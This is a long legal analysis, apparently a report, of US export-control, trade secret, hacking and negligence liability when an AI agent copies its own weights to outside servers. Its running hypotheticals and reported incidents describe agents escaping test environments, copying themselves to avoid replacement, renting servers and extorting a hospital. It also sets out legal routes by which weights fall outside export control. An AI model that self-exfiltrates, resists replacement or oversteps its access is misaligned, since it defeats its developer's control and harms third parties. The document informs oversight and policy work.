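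Read literally, the rule lets an agent remove its own weights from export control by posting them. The rest of section 734.7 supports this reading. It keeps some encryption software and some computer files for making guns under control even after publication, but makes no such exception for weights. It requires an intention to publish only for work submitted to recipients such as journals, researchers or conference organisers. Copyright wouldn't keep the weights under control either, because BIS doesn't count it as a restriction on dissemination.

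The government would reply, sensibly, that BIS can't have meant to let a thief decontrol stolen technology. But BIS considered the problem and left it to other laws. The most obvious is trade secret law, which probably doesn't cover an agent that copies its developer's own weights.

The literal reading is probably right for people who download the weights from the repository. They receive published technology and don't need a licence to pass it on, even to a blacklisted company. The upload is harder to classify if the repository's servers are abroad. The files would have left the United States shortly before anyone could see them, and a prosecutor could call that an export of unpublished technology. The developer would answer that uploading and posting are a single act of publication.

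If the servers are in the United States, the upload doesn't cross a border. Under section 734.17, making certain encryption software available to people abroad is an export unless the person providing it takes adequate precautions. The section has no equivalent rule for other technology.

Weights posted online can remain a trade secret and still count as published under export law. If they are online for an hour and nobody downloads them, the trade secret has probably survived. But the public could have obtained them during that hour, which may be enough to make them "published" under section 734.7 and so take them outside export controls. It is unclear whether taking the weights down would bring them back under those controls.

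The exclusion doesn't apply merely because the public can use a model. The Harvard Law Review suggests that wide dissemination might have given Anthropic a way out of the June letter. That argument is unconvincing for weights, because Anthropic sold access to its models but kept the weights private.

### Encrypted copies

Section 734.18 provides that sending, taking or storing encrypted technology isn't an export if the transfer meets four conditions:

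- The technology is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a specified US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the technology in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so the exclusion covers a company that keeps an encrypted backup abroad. If the agent encrypts the weights properly, sends them to Frankfurt and leaves the key on the developer's system, there has been no export, even though the host can access the encrypted files.

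An ordinary secure connection probably doesn't qualify for the exclusion, since it encrypts the files only until they reach the rented server. A running copy has a similar problem, because the server normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. The exclusion is therefore much more useful for a dormant backup than for a running copy. If the agent later sends the decryption key, section 734.19 may require a licence for that transfer, but only if it is made with knowledge that it will lead to an unauthorised release.

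The condition about embargoed countries excludes only intentional storage, which produces an odd result when an agent picks the server. Suppose the agent stores an encrypted copy in China because a machine there was cheap, and nobody at the developer knows. The law doesn't recognise an agent as having intentions of its own. On that view, the storage wasn't intentional, so the transfer still qualifies and isn't an export. But a court might treat the agent's choice as the company's, and it would be hard to argue that the storage was unintentional once the developer found the copy and decided to leave it there.

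### When unlisted technology still needs a licence

The end of the diffusion rule removed one reason for needing a licence but left the others in place. Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* that the catch-all controls still apply to US-origin items that aren't on any control list.

Some of the remaining licence requirements depend on the destination. Sending even EAR99 technology to Cuba, Iran or North Korea generally requires permission from the US government. China is under a US arms embargo, but an ordinary Chinese company can usually receive EAR99 items without a licence.

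Other controls depend on the recipient. A company's entry on the Entity List specifies which items need a licence, and many entries cover everything subject to the EAR. Both this control and the one on destinations apply even if nobody at the developer knew about the transfer. An agent that rents the cheapest available server without checking the host's name against the list could easily cause a violation.

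The controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses are harder to apply to self-exfiltration. They mostly depend on what the exporter knows about the recipient's plans, and in the running case no person at the developer knew there was a recipient. BIS can instead require a licence by sending the developer an is-informed letter, but it would need to know about the transfer first.

Treasury Department sanctions are separate from the EAR. If the host is under blocking sanctions, paying it for a server is normally prohibited, whatever is on the server. Encrypting the weights may mean that the transfer doesn't count as an export under section 734.18, but it doesn't make the payment lawful.

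### The running case by destination and date

The table assumes that the agent didn't encrypt the weights and that the model was advanced enough to fall under 4E091. The blacklisted host's server is abroad, and the host's Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR. The public repository is on US servers.

The January column uses the compliance date for the diffusion rule's conditions on guarding weights and leaves out BIS's promise not to enforce the rule.

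| Destination | 15 January 2026, diffusion rule as written | 20 June 2026, Fable or Mythos weights | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, ordinary US host | No licence for the transfer or for the host's regular foreign employees | No licence for the transfer; licence needed for a release to any foreign person | No licence for the transfer; usually none for a release |
| Frankfurt, ordinary German host | Licence needed unless the host met the security conditions | Licence needed under the letter | No licence |
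| Blacklisted foreign host | Licence needed | Licence needed under both the letter and the Entity List | Licence needed |
| Public repository | Probably no licence | Probably no licence, but the letter makes this less certain | Probably no licence |

Germany was a favoured destination, but a server that an agent rented there overnight almost certainly wouldn't have met the security conditions of the licence exception, so a transfer to Frankfurt in January would have needed a licence. BIS would have presumed approval of an application, but nobody had applied.

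The letter would almost certainly cover a transfer to Frankfurt in June, because it applied to exports "to any destination worldwide", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Its legal basis could still be challenged, but the dispute over remote access wouldn't matter here.

The letter also made Virginia riskier than before, because on 20 June the letter had no exemption for the host's permanent foreign employees like the one in the diffusion rule. The exemptions granted six days later would probably not have helped. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), an annex to the second letter named the trusted partners. An unknown hosting company is unlikely to have been among them.

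The repository is the least certain case in June. One of the letter's two legal grounds, section 744.22(b), applies to items subject to the EAR, and published weights no longer are. But the letter also relied directly on the Export Control Reform Act, so the government could argue that an unauthorised posting didn't end the licence requirement.

The withdrawal of the licence requirement on 30 June doesn't excuse a transfer made on 20 June. The third letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says only that a licence is "no longer required", which applies to later transfers.

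By December, neither the diffusion rule nor the letter is in force. The notice of 19 November tightened controls on chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but it also removed the only list entry written for model weights. If an agent sent the weights of a leading US model to an unlisted commercial host in Shanghai, the transfer would therefore ordinarily need no licence. BIS could change this quickly with another letter or a new listing, but it would have to act before the transfer.

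A host can also be an unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. In December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary can therefore usually receive the weights without a licence, provided that it isn't acting for its parent. If the suspension ends in January as scheduled, the same transfer would then need a licence.

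## Who could be held liable

If an agent sends weights to a blacklisted host without a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has to find a person or company to penalise. An owner suing over a trade secret also has to find someone to sue. In the running example, the developer, the staff who gave the agent its credentials, the host, and anyone who later runs or sells the copy could be liable. If a customer had deployed the agent, the customer could be liable too.

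The possible claims differ in how much of the agent's behaviour a court must attribute to a person or company. A civil export case requires an act of sending. A trade secret claim usually also requires that someone knew, or had reason to know, that something was wrong. Negligence requires neither, because it concerns careless decisions that people made beforehand.

### How a company answers for its software

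In agency law, an agent is a person, unlike the products that AI developers call agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a widely cited summary of the case law, describes a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that software does not consent. Human agents are also liable for exceeding their authority. In one of their examples, an agent authorized to spend $100 on a delivery spends $150 and owes the principal the difference.

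The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, the developer in the running case copied its own weights with a malfunctioning tool. This makes the copying easy to attribute to the developer, but it doesn't establish that the developer knew about it. Similarly, if a company's crane drops a load on a parked car, the act is the company's, but whether the company knew of the danger depends on what the people running the crane knew.

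Vicarious liability would go further. It makes an employer liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was careful. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) proposes treating AI systems as agents for this purpose. This would help injured people, who wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

The analogy to employment also limits the developer's liability. Under the Restatement, employees act outside the scope of employment when they pursue an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve the employer in any way. An AI agent that makes an unauthorised backup is still trying to do its job, so the developer would be liable. An agent that copies itself to avoid replacement arguably isn't. The developer would then escape liability for the agent's worst behaviour, which is a poor result for a rule meant to protect outsiders.

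Attributing knowledge to a company raises the same difficulty. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its human agents know, if the facts matter to their work, but makes an exception for agents who act against the company for their own ends. A court that applied these rules to software would have to decide whose ends an escaping model was serving. It might do better to ask what the company's staff could have seen. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) covers people who had "reason to know" of a problem, and a company that ignored a security alert about its AI agent's notes may well have had reason to know what the notes recorded.

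Other scholars prefer to allocate responsibility directly. *How to Count AIs* quotes the law professor Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings". In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) worries about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm that neither its maker nor its user could predict. He proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for users where the risk is common knowledge. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability would cover much of the damage an escaped model might do, but it would also punish some companies that had taken every sensible precaution.

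*How to Count AIs* accepts that the law must connect each AI action to a human being, but doubts this will be enough once agents act for long periods without telling anyone. It proposes the A-corp, a company run by AIs and owned by people, whose actions would each carry a digital certificate. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If the agent in the running case had used the certificate to rent its server, the rental would clearly have been the A-corp's act. But an uncertified action wouldn't legally be the A-corp's, so if the agent copied itself without the certificate, the court would still have much the same problem connecting the copying to a person.

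None of this is law yet. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will apply existing agency law, product liability law, contracts and statutes. Most judges would probably start by treating the agent as a tool, since that doesn't require them to decide what kind of thing an AI agent is.

### The developer, its staff and its customers in a trade secret case

The developer is the victim in the original running case, and no theory of agency changes that, because the weights are its own.

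If a customer owns the weights, the tool view is enough to give the customer a serious claim against the developer. The developer already knew it had a duty to keep the weights secret, so the court only needs to attribute the model's disclosure to the developer.

If an agent breaks into an unrelated company and takes its weights, the agent's developer is harder to hold liable, because at the time only the agent has any record of how the weights were obtained. Unless the developer's staff later use the files knowing how they were obtained, the victim must either have the agent's knowledge imputed to the developer or prove that the staff had reason to know.

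The engineer who gave the agent its credentials is an unlikely defendant, because setting permissions too broadly isn't acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. But if the engineer secretly told the agent to send the weights to a friend, the case is an ordinary theft by the engineer, who used the agent as a tool.

A customer's liability depends on where the weights are stored. Most customers of a closed model use it through an API and never hold the weights. If one of them asks the agent to tidy a database, and the agent gets into the developer's storage and copies its own weights, the customer had no reason to expect this, so a trade secret claim against the customer would probably fail.

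A few companies run a developer's weights on their own machines under licence. If an agent in a licensee's system copies those weights to a third party's server, the licensee has exposed the developer's trade secret in breach of its contract, and the developer is the natural plaintiff. The licensee could argue that its licence makes it an owner of the secret too, but a licence to run a model is a weak defence for allowing its weights to be copied elsewhere.

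### When a host or later user becomes liable

A host that rents out a server and never looks at the files does not violate the DTSA, because it has not learned any secret and an ordinary paid rental gives it no reason to suspect that the files contain one.

This changes once the host knows, or has reason to know, that it has a trade secret and that nobody meant to send it. Under the DTSA's rule on accident or mistake, the host can then be liable for using or disclosing the secret without consent, unless it had already materially changed its position. The rule suits self-exfiltration unusually well because it doesn't require an earlier wrongdoer. The main alternatives require improper means or a breached duty, and an agent's copying of its developer's own weights may involve neither.

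Suppose the copy arrives on Monday, and on Wednesday one of the host's engineers opens the folder, sees that it holds a language model and starts using it to write code. On Friday, the developer sends the host a letter identifying the files and asking it to stop. Any use after Friday is probably misappropriation. Whether Wednesday's use was misappropriation depends on what the engineer could tell from the files. If the developer's name was on them, the engineer probably already had reason to know.

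The host might argue that it had changed its position by Friday, for example by buying chips and signing up customers for a service built on the model. That defence works only if it did so before it knew or had reason to know the facts. It would have to explain why it thought it was free to sell a valuable model left on a rented disk.

The host might also object that the transfer was not an accident, because the agent planned it. This argument is unconvincing because the most sensible reading of "accident" here is something that no person intended, and the host would have to persuade the court to give legal weight to a program's plans.

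Merely storing the files remains a weak basis for a DTSA claim, even after the letter. If the host leaves them untouched, the developer may need a court order to get them back but will struggle to claim damages.

Someone who later buys the copy, or downloads it from a public repository, is more exposed to liability than the first host if the escape has been in the news, because the publicity gives them reason to know where the weights came from. But if the weights have spread so widely that they are no longer secret, there is no trade secret left for a new downloader to misappropriate.

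Selling the copy could also be criminal theft of a trade secret. A seller who knows where the files came from, wants the money and expects the developer to lose business meets the intent requirements, which an agent couldn't. The first person to commit a trade secret crime in the running case could therefore be someone who had no part in the escape.

### The developer as exporter

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define an exporter, in substance, as the person in the United States with authority to decide and control the sending of an item abroad. The developer fits that definition fairly well because it had the authority to control its weights, even though nobody used that authority on the night of the transfer.

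The developer would argue that a company isn't the exporter of something taken from it. BIS's guidance on hackers supports this argument when an outsider breaks in. The argument is much weaker when the developer's own software sent the files using the developer's credentials, which on the tool view means that the developer sent them.

The next question is whether it matters that no human knew. The leading authority is *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, a 1993 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1985, Iran Air ordered three American signal generators, which are used to test electronics, from a German supplier. The supplier delivered them in Frankfurt, and the airline flew them to Iran without the required US licence. Earlier invoices for the goods carried a warning against diverting them, but the one Iran Air received did not.

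An administrative judge dismissed the charge because the government hadn't shown that Iran Air knowingly broke the law. The Commerce Department insisted that civil penalties don't require proof of knowledge and fined the airline $100,000, then the maximum. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the court, accepted the department's reading, partly because the department had deleted the word "knowingly" from the relevant regulation in 1980. The administrative judge had thought the errors deserved no more than a warning, and the court sent the case back for a properly reasoned penalty.

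*Iran Air* would count against the developer, but it doesn't fit the running case exactly. The airline knew it was flying equipment to Tehran but didn't know that it needed a licence. In the running case, nobody at the developer knew that anything was being transferred. Strict liability removes the need to prove a guilty mind, but BIS would still have to show that the developer acted, which again depends on treating the agent as the developer's tool.

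The decision is also less secure than it was. Ginsburg deferred to the agency's reasonable reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, though it left earlier decisions in place. Congress has also replaced the statute. However, in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit noted that the 2018 Act expressly kept the existing regulations in force. The court also recognised that some violations still carry strict liability.

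BIS would therefore probably win a civil case over a transfer to a blacklisted host. The developer's best defence would be that it had guarded the weights carefully and the agent had defeated real safeguards, which would make the transfer look more like a theft. The developer in the running case can't use this defence, because its agent used the password it had been given.

### Causing, aiding and storing

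BIS can also pursue people who help with a violation. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, no person may "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a prohibited act. If this provision is read as not requiring knowledge, it could cover the engineer who set the agent's permissions and the host that supplied the server.

That reading is plausible. In 2017, BIS charged FedEx with 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to recipients on the Entity List. FedEx's screening software had flagged only names that matched the list exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, having already paid $370,000 over earlier shipments. It then sued to stop Commerce from applying strict liability to carriers, and lost in 2022.

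Because Congress has exempted export decisions from ordinary judicial review, FedEx had to show an extreme and obvious error. The court therefore didn't hold that Commerce had the best reading of the law.

Two years later, the same court took a narrower view of liability for helping in a case about illegal food imports. The Agriculture Department had fined Amazon $1 million because foreign sellers sent prohibited meat, poultry and leaves to its warehouses. Chief Judge Srinivasan set the fine aside in the D.C. Circuit's *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2024). Relying on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Twitter, he held that civil liability for aiding and abetting normally requires conscious and culpable participation. For example, a cab driver who unknowingly takes a thief to a shop isn't liable for the theft, even though the ride contributed to it.

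*Amazon* should protect a host that rents out servers automatically, but Srinivasan left the FedEx decision standing, stressing that export controls concern national security and that FedEx had faced a tougher standard of review. A cautious host would still check its customers against the Entity List, though that wouldn't help if the customer is a US developer who isn't on it.

Under his reasoning, BIS would also do better to charge the developer with making the export itself than with causing the violation. He read "cause" alongside "aid" and "abet", so a developer accused of causing the violation could argue that it is liable only if it took part knowingly. Amazon conceded that strict liability could apply to people who directly commit a violation, and the decision doesn't change that.

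A different rule, BIS's *Part 764*, forbids storing, using, selling, financing or servicing an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. Unlike the DTSA, this rule covers storage, so a blacklisted host that receives an unlicensed copy, learns that the transfer was illegal and keeps the files could break it without running the model.

The host might argue that there was no earlier violation, because no person made the transfer. This argument succeeds only if a court refuses to attribute the agent's act to the developer, so the host has an interest in the developer's defence.

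Being foreign wouldn't fully protect the host from liability either, as Iran Air's case shows. Collecting a fine abroad is difficult, but BIS can also cut a company off from US goods and technology, which would hurt a hosting business that relies on American chips.

### What makes an export violation a crime

Criminal liability requires willfulness, which BIS's settlement guidelines describe as deciding to act while knowing that the action would break US law. Each crime carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

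Nobody in the running case acted willfully on the night of the transfer. Attributing the agent's conduct to the developer would establish an act, but not a human decision to break the law. A prosecutor might cite the agent's notes recording that the host was blacklisted, but using them to convict a company whose employees were all asleep would require a very broad reading of willfulness.

The employees' legal position changes once they discover the copy. If a manager learns that it is on a blacklisted firm's server, understands that further dealings need a licence and sends the host the decryption key anyway, a prosecutor could charge the manager for that decision. An engineer who merely failed to foresee the problem would at most be a witness.

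### What the civil penalty would be

The U.S. Code sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) gives the inflation-adjusted sum as $374,474 from January 2025. The sum didn't rise in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented publication of the October price data needed for the calculation, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

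The transaction value of most exports appears on an invoice, but an agent that copies its own weights to a server has made no sale. When there is no sale, BIS's settlement guidelines allow officials to consider the market value of the item, the economic benefit to the company, or both. In a self-exfiltration case, these two amounts can differ by billions of dollars.

Suppose the agent sends one copy of the weights to a blacklisted host and pays $3,000 to rent the server, and that a company would have paid $200 million for a licence to hold the weights. Both figures are invented. The upper figure is $2 billion, roughly the reported cost of developing ChatGPT-5.

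Under the guidelines, the starting point for the penalty depends on whether the company disclosed the violation itself and whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. In an ordinary case, the starting point is up to half the transaction value if the company disclosed the violation and up to the full value if it did not. In an egregious case, the same fractions apply to the statutory maximum.

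| How to value the transfer | Transaction value | Statutory maximum | Ordinary case, disclosed | Ordinary case, undisclosed | Egregious case, disclosed | Egregious case, undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's benefit | $0 | $374,474 | $0 | $0 | $187,237 | $374,474 |
| Server rent | $3,000 | $374,474 | Up to $1,500 | Up to $3,000 | Up to $187,237 | Up to $374,474 |
| Price of a licence | $200 million | $400 million | Up to $100 million | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million | Up to $400 million |
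| Development cost | $2 billion | $4 billion | Up to $1 billion | Up to $2 billion | Up to $2 billion | Up to $4 billion |

Each of these valuations is flawed. The developer gained nothing, but a value of zero leaves out what the recipient got. The rent is the only price anyone paid, but it would have been the same for any other files. Development cost measures what the developer spent, but the developer still has its model, and the market value of one extra copy may be far lower. A licence price is the most sensible measure, but developers rarely sell the weights of their best models, least of all to blacklisted firms.

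The developer would argue that the fixed sum should apply because there was no transaction to value. BIS would point to the guidelines' mention of market value, and it would be odd if giving away a leading model carried a smaller maximum penalty than selling it cheaply. But a billion-dollar penalty for an unintended transfer would be open to serious challenge, and *Iran Air* shows that a court can require reasons for a penalty even when it accepts strict liability.

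The guidelines describe many violations as isolated and merely careless, and say that a warning letter or no action may be enough in those cases. Recklessness makes a harsher response more likely, and officials consider whether there were warning signs. A developer that had recorded earlier escape attempts by the same model would have trouble claiming that this one was unexpected.

BIS can treat each transfer as a separate violation, so four copies to four blacklisted hosts would raise the fixed maximum to $1,497,896. Officials may be more lenient when repeated violations come from a single inadvertent error. Losing export privileges could hurt a company that sells worldwide more than the smaller fines would.

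### Why lawyers turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

After the incidents of July 2026, lawyers focused on a different statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. This made sense because the public record showed intrusions into other companies' systems but no stolen weights. As a result, much of their advice does not apply well to self-exfiltration.

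*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could be liable for recklessness if it disables a model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. That broadly describes OpenAI's July test. *Control Failure* (Dillingham) adds that the safety monitors were off and that the incident happened during internal testing, a stage few laws cover. The only intended connection was a channel for downloading software, but the agents went through it and launched more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face.

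The lawyers rely on section 1030(a)(5)(B), but its wording poses a difficulty. It covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. The access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. OpenAI's staff intended the models to attack test targets, but they don't appear to have intended access to Hugging Face.

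Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 decision by the federal appeals court in New York. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He hadn't meant to cause that damage, but the court upheld his conviction because the statute then required intentional access, not intentional harm.

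*Morris* is the older case closest to a self-copying AI, and it shows that a person can be liable without choosing each machine a program enters. But Morris built his program to get into computers he had no permission to use in that way, whereas OpenAI built a test environment to keep its agents in. A jury could decide that the environment was so flimsy that its designers must have expected an escape, but that wouldn't quite establish that they intended it.

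The other example, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, has a similar weakness. The court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged cars, but the company sent the update deliberately, so its access was intentional.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. The order can make prosecutors keener to bring cases, but it can't remove an element that Congress put in the definition of a crime. Cohen and colleagues also give the order great weight, and they overstate its effect when they conclude that companies may face exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier.

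The CFAA is of little use in the running case, because the agent used valid credentials on its developer's own system and then rented a server in the normal way. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to obtain information from a computer doesn't exceed authorised access merely by obtaining it for a bad purpose. If the agent had broken into an outside machine to store its weights, as agents did in the replication experiment, the machine's owner could consider a civil claim under section 1030(g), but would still need to identify a person who intended the access.

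Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had decided how to measure that intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They recommend that companies document every decision to relax a safeguard. This is sound advice, but a record that shows careful thought also proves that somebody knew about the risk.

### Strangers whom the copy harms

Suppose the copy in Virginia starts running, finds a weakness in a hospital's computers and shuts them down to demand a ransom that would pay for its rented servers. A patient is injured because the staff can't open a medical record. The patient's natural claim against the developer is negligence, which requires showing that the developer owed the patient reasonable care and that its failure to take that care caused the injury.

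A plaintiff could avoid most of the problems of attribution by suing over people's decisions to give an agent access to its own weights, leave outgoing traffic unrestricted and ignore earlier warnings. The court then wouldn't need to decide what the agent knew.

The developer's best defence was once that the harm was unforeseeable, but that defence is much weaker now that developers test for self-exfiltration and several have published the results. It is stronger if the injury happened in an unusual way or if another person intervened. If a criminal gang had found the copy and used it against the hospital, the developer would argue that the gang was the real cause. Courts don't always accept this argument, particularly when the danger of criminal misuse was the reason for taking precautions.

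A business that only lost money would have a harder time recovering damages than an injured patient. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract or special relationship. A company whose website went down for a week might therefore recover nothing, no matter how careless the developer was.

Proof could be harder still, because the escaped copy has the same weights as the model that the developer sells to thousands of customers. The patient has to show that the attack came from the copy and not from an ordinary user's session. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical case in which a crowd of agents routes a home network through a defence contractor's systems. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody will claim the one that approved the plan. In the patient's case, server logs might show where the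 attack came from, if the host kept them.

The hosting company may be a better defendant if it was told that an escaped model was running on its machine and let it keep running. Until it was told, it would argue that it can't inspect every customer's files. Anyone who knowingly used the copy would be easier to sue than either company.

Product liability could help an injured person in some cases, because it can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. It applies more readily to a model sold or deployed to customers than to one used only inside the company. The developer would argue that it never put the internal model on the market. The injured person would then have to rely on a negligence claim, even though internal models may have the fewest safeguards.

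### Versions of the case in which nobody is liable

As of December 2026, nobody is likely to be liable if the agent sends its developer's weights to an ordinary host in Virginia or Frankfurt and the files sit there unused. The developer owns the secret, the transfer needs no licence, the host is unaware of the copying, and no third party has been harmed. The lack of liability is less alarming than it sounds because the only party with a grievance is the company whose agent made the copy.

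Posting the weights to a public repository can have the same result, with much greater consequences. The posting probably needs no export licence, and once the weights are no longer secret, people who later run the model do not misappropriate a trade secret. Early downloaders who knew the weights had escaped may be liable, but finding them and proving what they knew would be slow.

If the agent copies the weights to a blacklisted foreign host, the developer probably faces strict civil liability. That liability would not apply if the agent had encrypted the weights in a way that kept the transfer from counting as an export, but paying the host could still violate Treasury sanctions. If the weights belong to a customer, the developer can expect at least a contract claim, unless the contract excludes it.

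A running copy can also harm strangers even if its developer took every reasonable precaution and so wasn't negligent. Suppose the copy moves between servers it rents with money it has earned, the hosts don't know about it, and nobody instructed it to do what it did. Under present law, the injured person would probably have no one to sue successfully.

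## What the developer can and must do after a copy has left

Even if nobody is liable for the transfer, the developer still has to get the copy deleted and work out whether it must tell anyone. US law gives the developer little help against a host that has done nothing wrong, and rarely requires a report about a copy that hasn't hurt anybody. A voluntary European code does require its signatories to report such a copy within five days.

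### The first day

The developer should stop the agent, cancel its credentials and save the logs, including the agent's notes. Before doing anything with the copy, the developer should check the host's name against the Entity List and the Treasury Department's sanctions lists, because the export rules restrict what anyone may do with an item that left the country illegally.

If the agent rented the server in the developer's name, the developer's staff can log in to the account, record whether anyone has opened or run the files, look for further copies and then delete the files. This may take an hour. They should work in that order, because deletion could destroy the only evidence of who read the weights.

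A copy in an account under another name is harder to get deleted, because the developer is then a stranger asking the host to delete a customer's files. A careful host will want proof of ownership or a court order.

### Writing to the host

The developer's letter should identify the files, explain that they are a trade secret nobody meant to send, and ask the host to leave them unopened, keep its access logs and delete the files on request. Once the host has read the letter, any use or disclosure of the files is probably misappropriation. But the letter doesn't force the host to comply, because the DTSA has no takedown procedure.

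The letter can also backfire, because the host may learn from it that one customer's disk holds a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A reputable hosting company is unlikely to exploit this, so the developer should write to it. If the developer distrusts the host, it would do better to go to court first. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side under Rule 65, the ordinary rule on injunctions.

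### Injunctions and damages

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1836 (*Civil proceedings*), the owner of a trade secret can sue when someone has misappropriated it. The court can forbid actual or threatened misappropriation and order steps to protect the secret, which could include deleting every copy and handing over the logs.

A host that has never opened the files and offers to help has neither misappropriated the secret nor threatened to, so the developer has no real claim against it. The host might still agree to a court order to protect itself if the account holder complains later. The developer has a much stronger claim against a host that refuses to delete the files and says it will test them, because that is a threat to use the secret.

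In the Frankfurt version of the running case, a US court may have no power over a German company that does no business in the United States. The developer might then have to ask a German court for an order under German trade secret law.

Damages depend on what the host did with the weights. The developer can recover its actual loss, plus any gain to the host that the loss doesn't already include. Suppose a host runs the model after getting the letter and makes $2 million in profit, while the developer loses $5 million. If $1 million of the host's profit is already counted in the developer's loss, the developer could recover $6 million. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court could add up to twice that amount, for a total of up to $18 million. Instead of measuring loss and gain, the court could base compensation on a reasonable royalty.

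In exceptional circumstances, the court can let the defendant keep using the secret if it pays a royalty. A host that had innocently built a business on the weights might ask for this, though a judge would probably hesitate to license an escaped frontier model against its developer's wishes.

The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation. An owner that sues in bad faith may have to pay the defendant's legal fees, so it has good reason not to sue an innocent host merely to make it act faster.

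### Why a court would probably refuse to seize the server

The DTSA also allows ex parte seizure, in which a court orders property seized before the other side can respond. This remedy probably isn't available in the running case, even though a stolen file could spread within minutes.

To get a seizure order under the DTSA, the applicant must show that the person who has the property probably misappropriated the secret "by improper means", or conspired to do so. An innocent host did neither. Even a host that becomes liable later, by using files it knows arrived by accident, hasn't necessarily used improper means. The DTSA therefore allows liability in some cases where it doesn't allow seizure, and most cases of self-exfiltration are of this kind.

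The applicant must also show that the host would evade or ignore an ordinary order, and would hide, move or destroy the files if warned. A commercial hosting company is unlikely to do any of this. A running copy of the model might move itself to another server, but this requirement applies to the person who has the property and any "persons" acting with them, and the model isn't a person.

Courts have been reluctant to order seizure even against human suspects. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) describes a Florida court that refused to order the seizure of a defendant's laptop because the circumstances weren't extraordinary enough. According to Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials*, the most cited order granting seizure is *Mission Capital Advisor v. Romaka*, in which the defendant had dodged service of a restraining order five times, skipped a hearing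 and lied about deleting the data. Congress had in mind defendants who were about to flee the country, pass on the secret immediately or defy the court, according to LexBlog. An engineer who has copied the weights to a disk at home and booked a flight would fit that description.

Seizure is also poorly suited to a shared server. The judge must weigh the harm to third parties, such as other customers with data on the same machine, and order the narrowest seizure that will work. A federal officer carries it out, and the developer's staff may not take part. The court keeps the disk offline and normally holds a hearing within seven days. If the seizure was wrongful, the developer owes damages. Seizure wouldn't help with a server in Frankfurt, because a US marshal can't seize a disk in Germany.

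### Telling BIS about a possible export violation

The Frankfurt transfer needed no licence in December 2026, so the developer has no violation to disclose. If the host turns out to be on the Entity List, the developer should contact BIS the same day.

Disclosure is voluntary, but it reduces the likely penalty, while deliberately hiding a significant apparent violation increases it. Under BIS's *Voluntary self-disclosure*, section 764.5 of the EAR, the company sends a short notice as soon as possible and a full account within 180 days. BIS wants prompt contact, by telephone if necessary, when there is still a chance to keep the item from unauthorised people, such as when the blacklisted host hasn't opened the copy.

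The developer gets credit only if its notice arrives before the government has learned of the violation from another source and started an investigation. The host or one of the developer's engineers may report it first. Under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, anyone who learns of a violation may tell the agency, though nobody has to.

Two parts of the full account would be awkward for a developer. The account must state the item's value in dollars, and that figure could later help to set the maximum penalty. BIS also recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports, so if an agent has been maintaining the company's systems for a year, somebody would have to check everything it sent abroad in that time.

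Disclosure doesn't guarantee leniency, since BIS can still refer the case for prosecution. But it is the better choice when the host is blacklisted, because the government could learn of the transfer anyway from the host, the payment records or the security staff who found it.

### Handling a copy that left illegally

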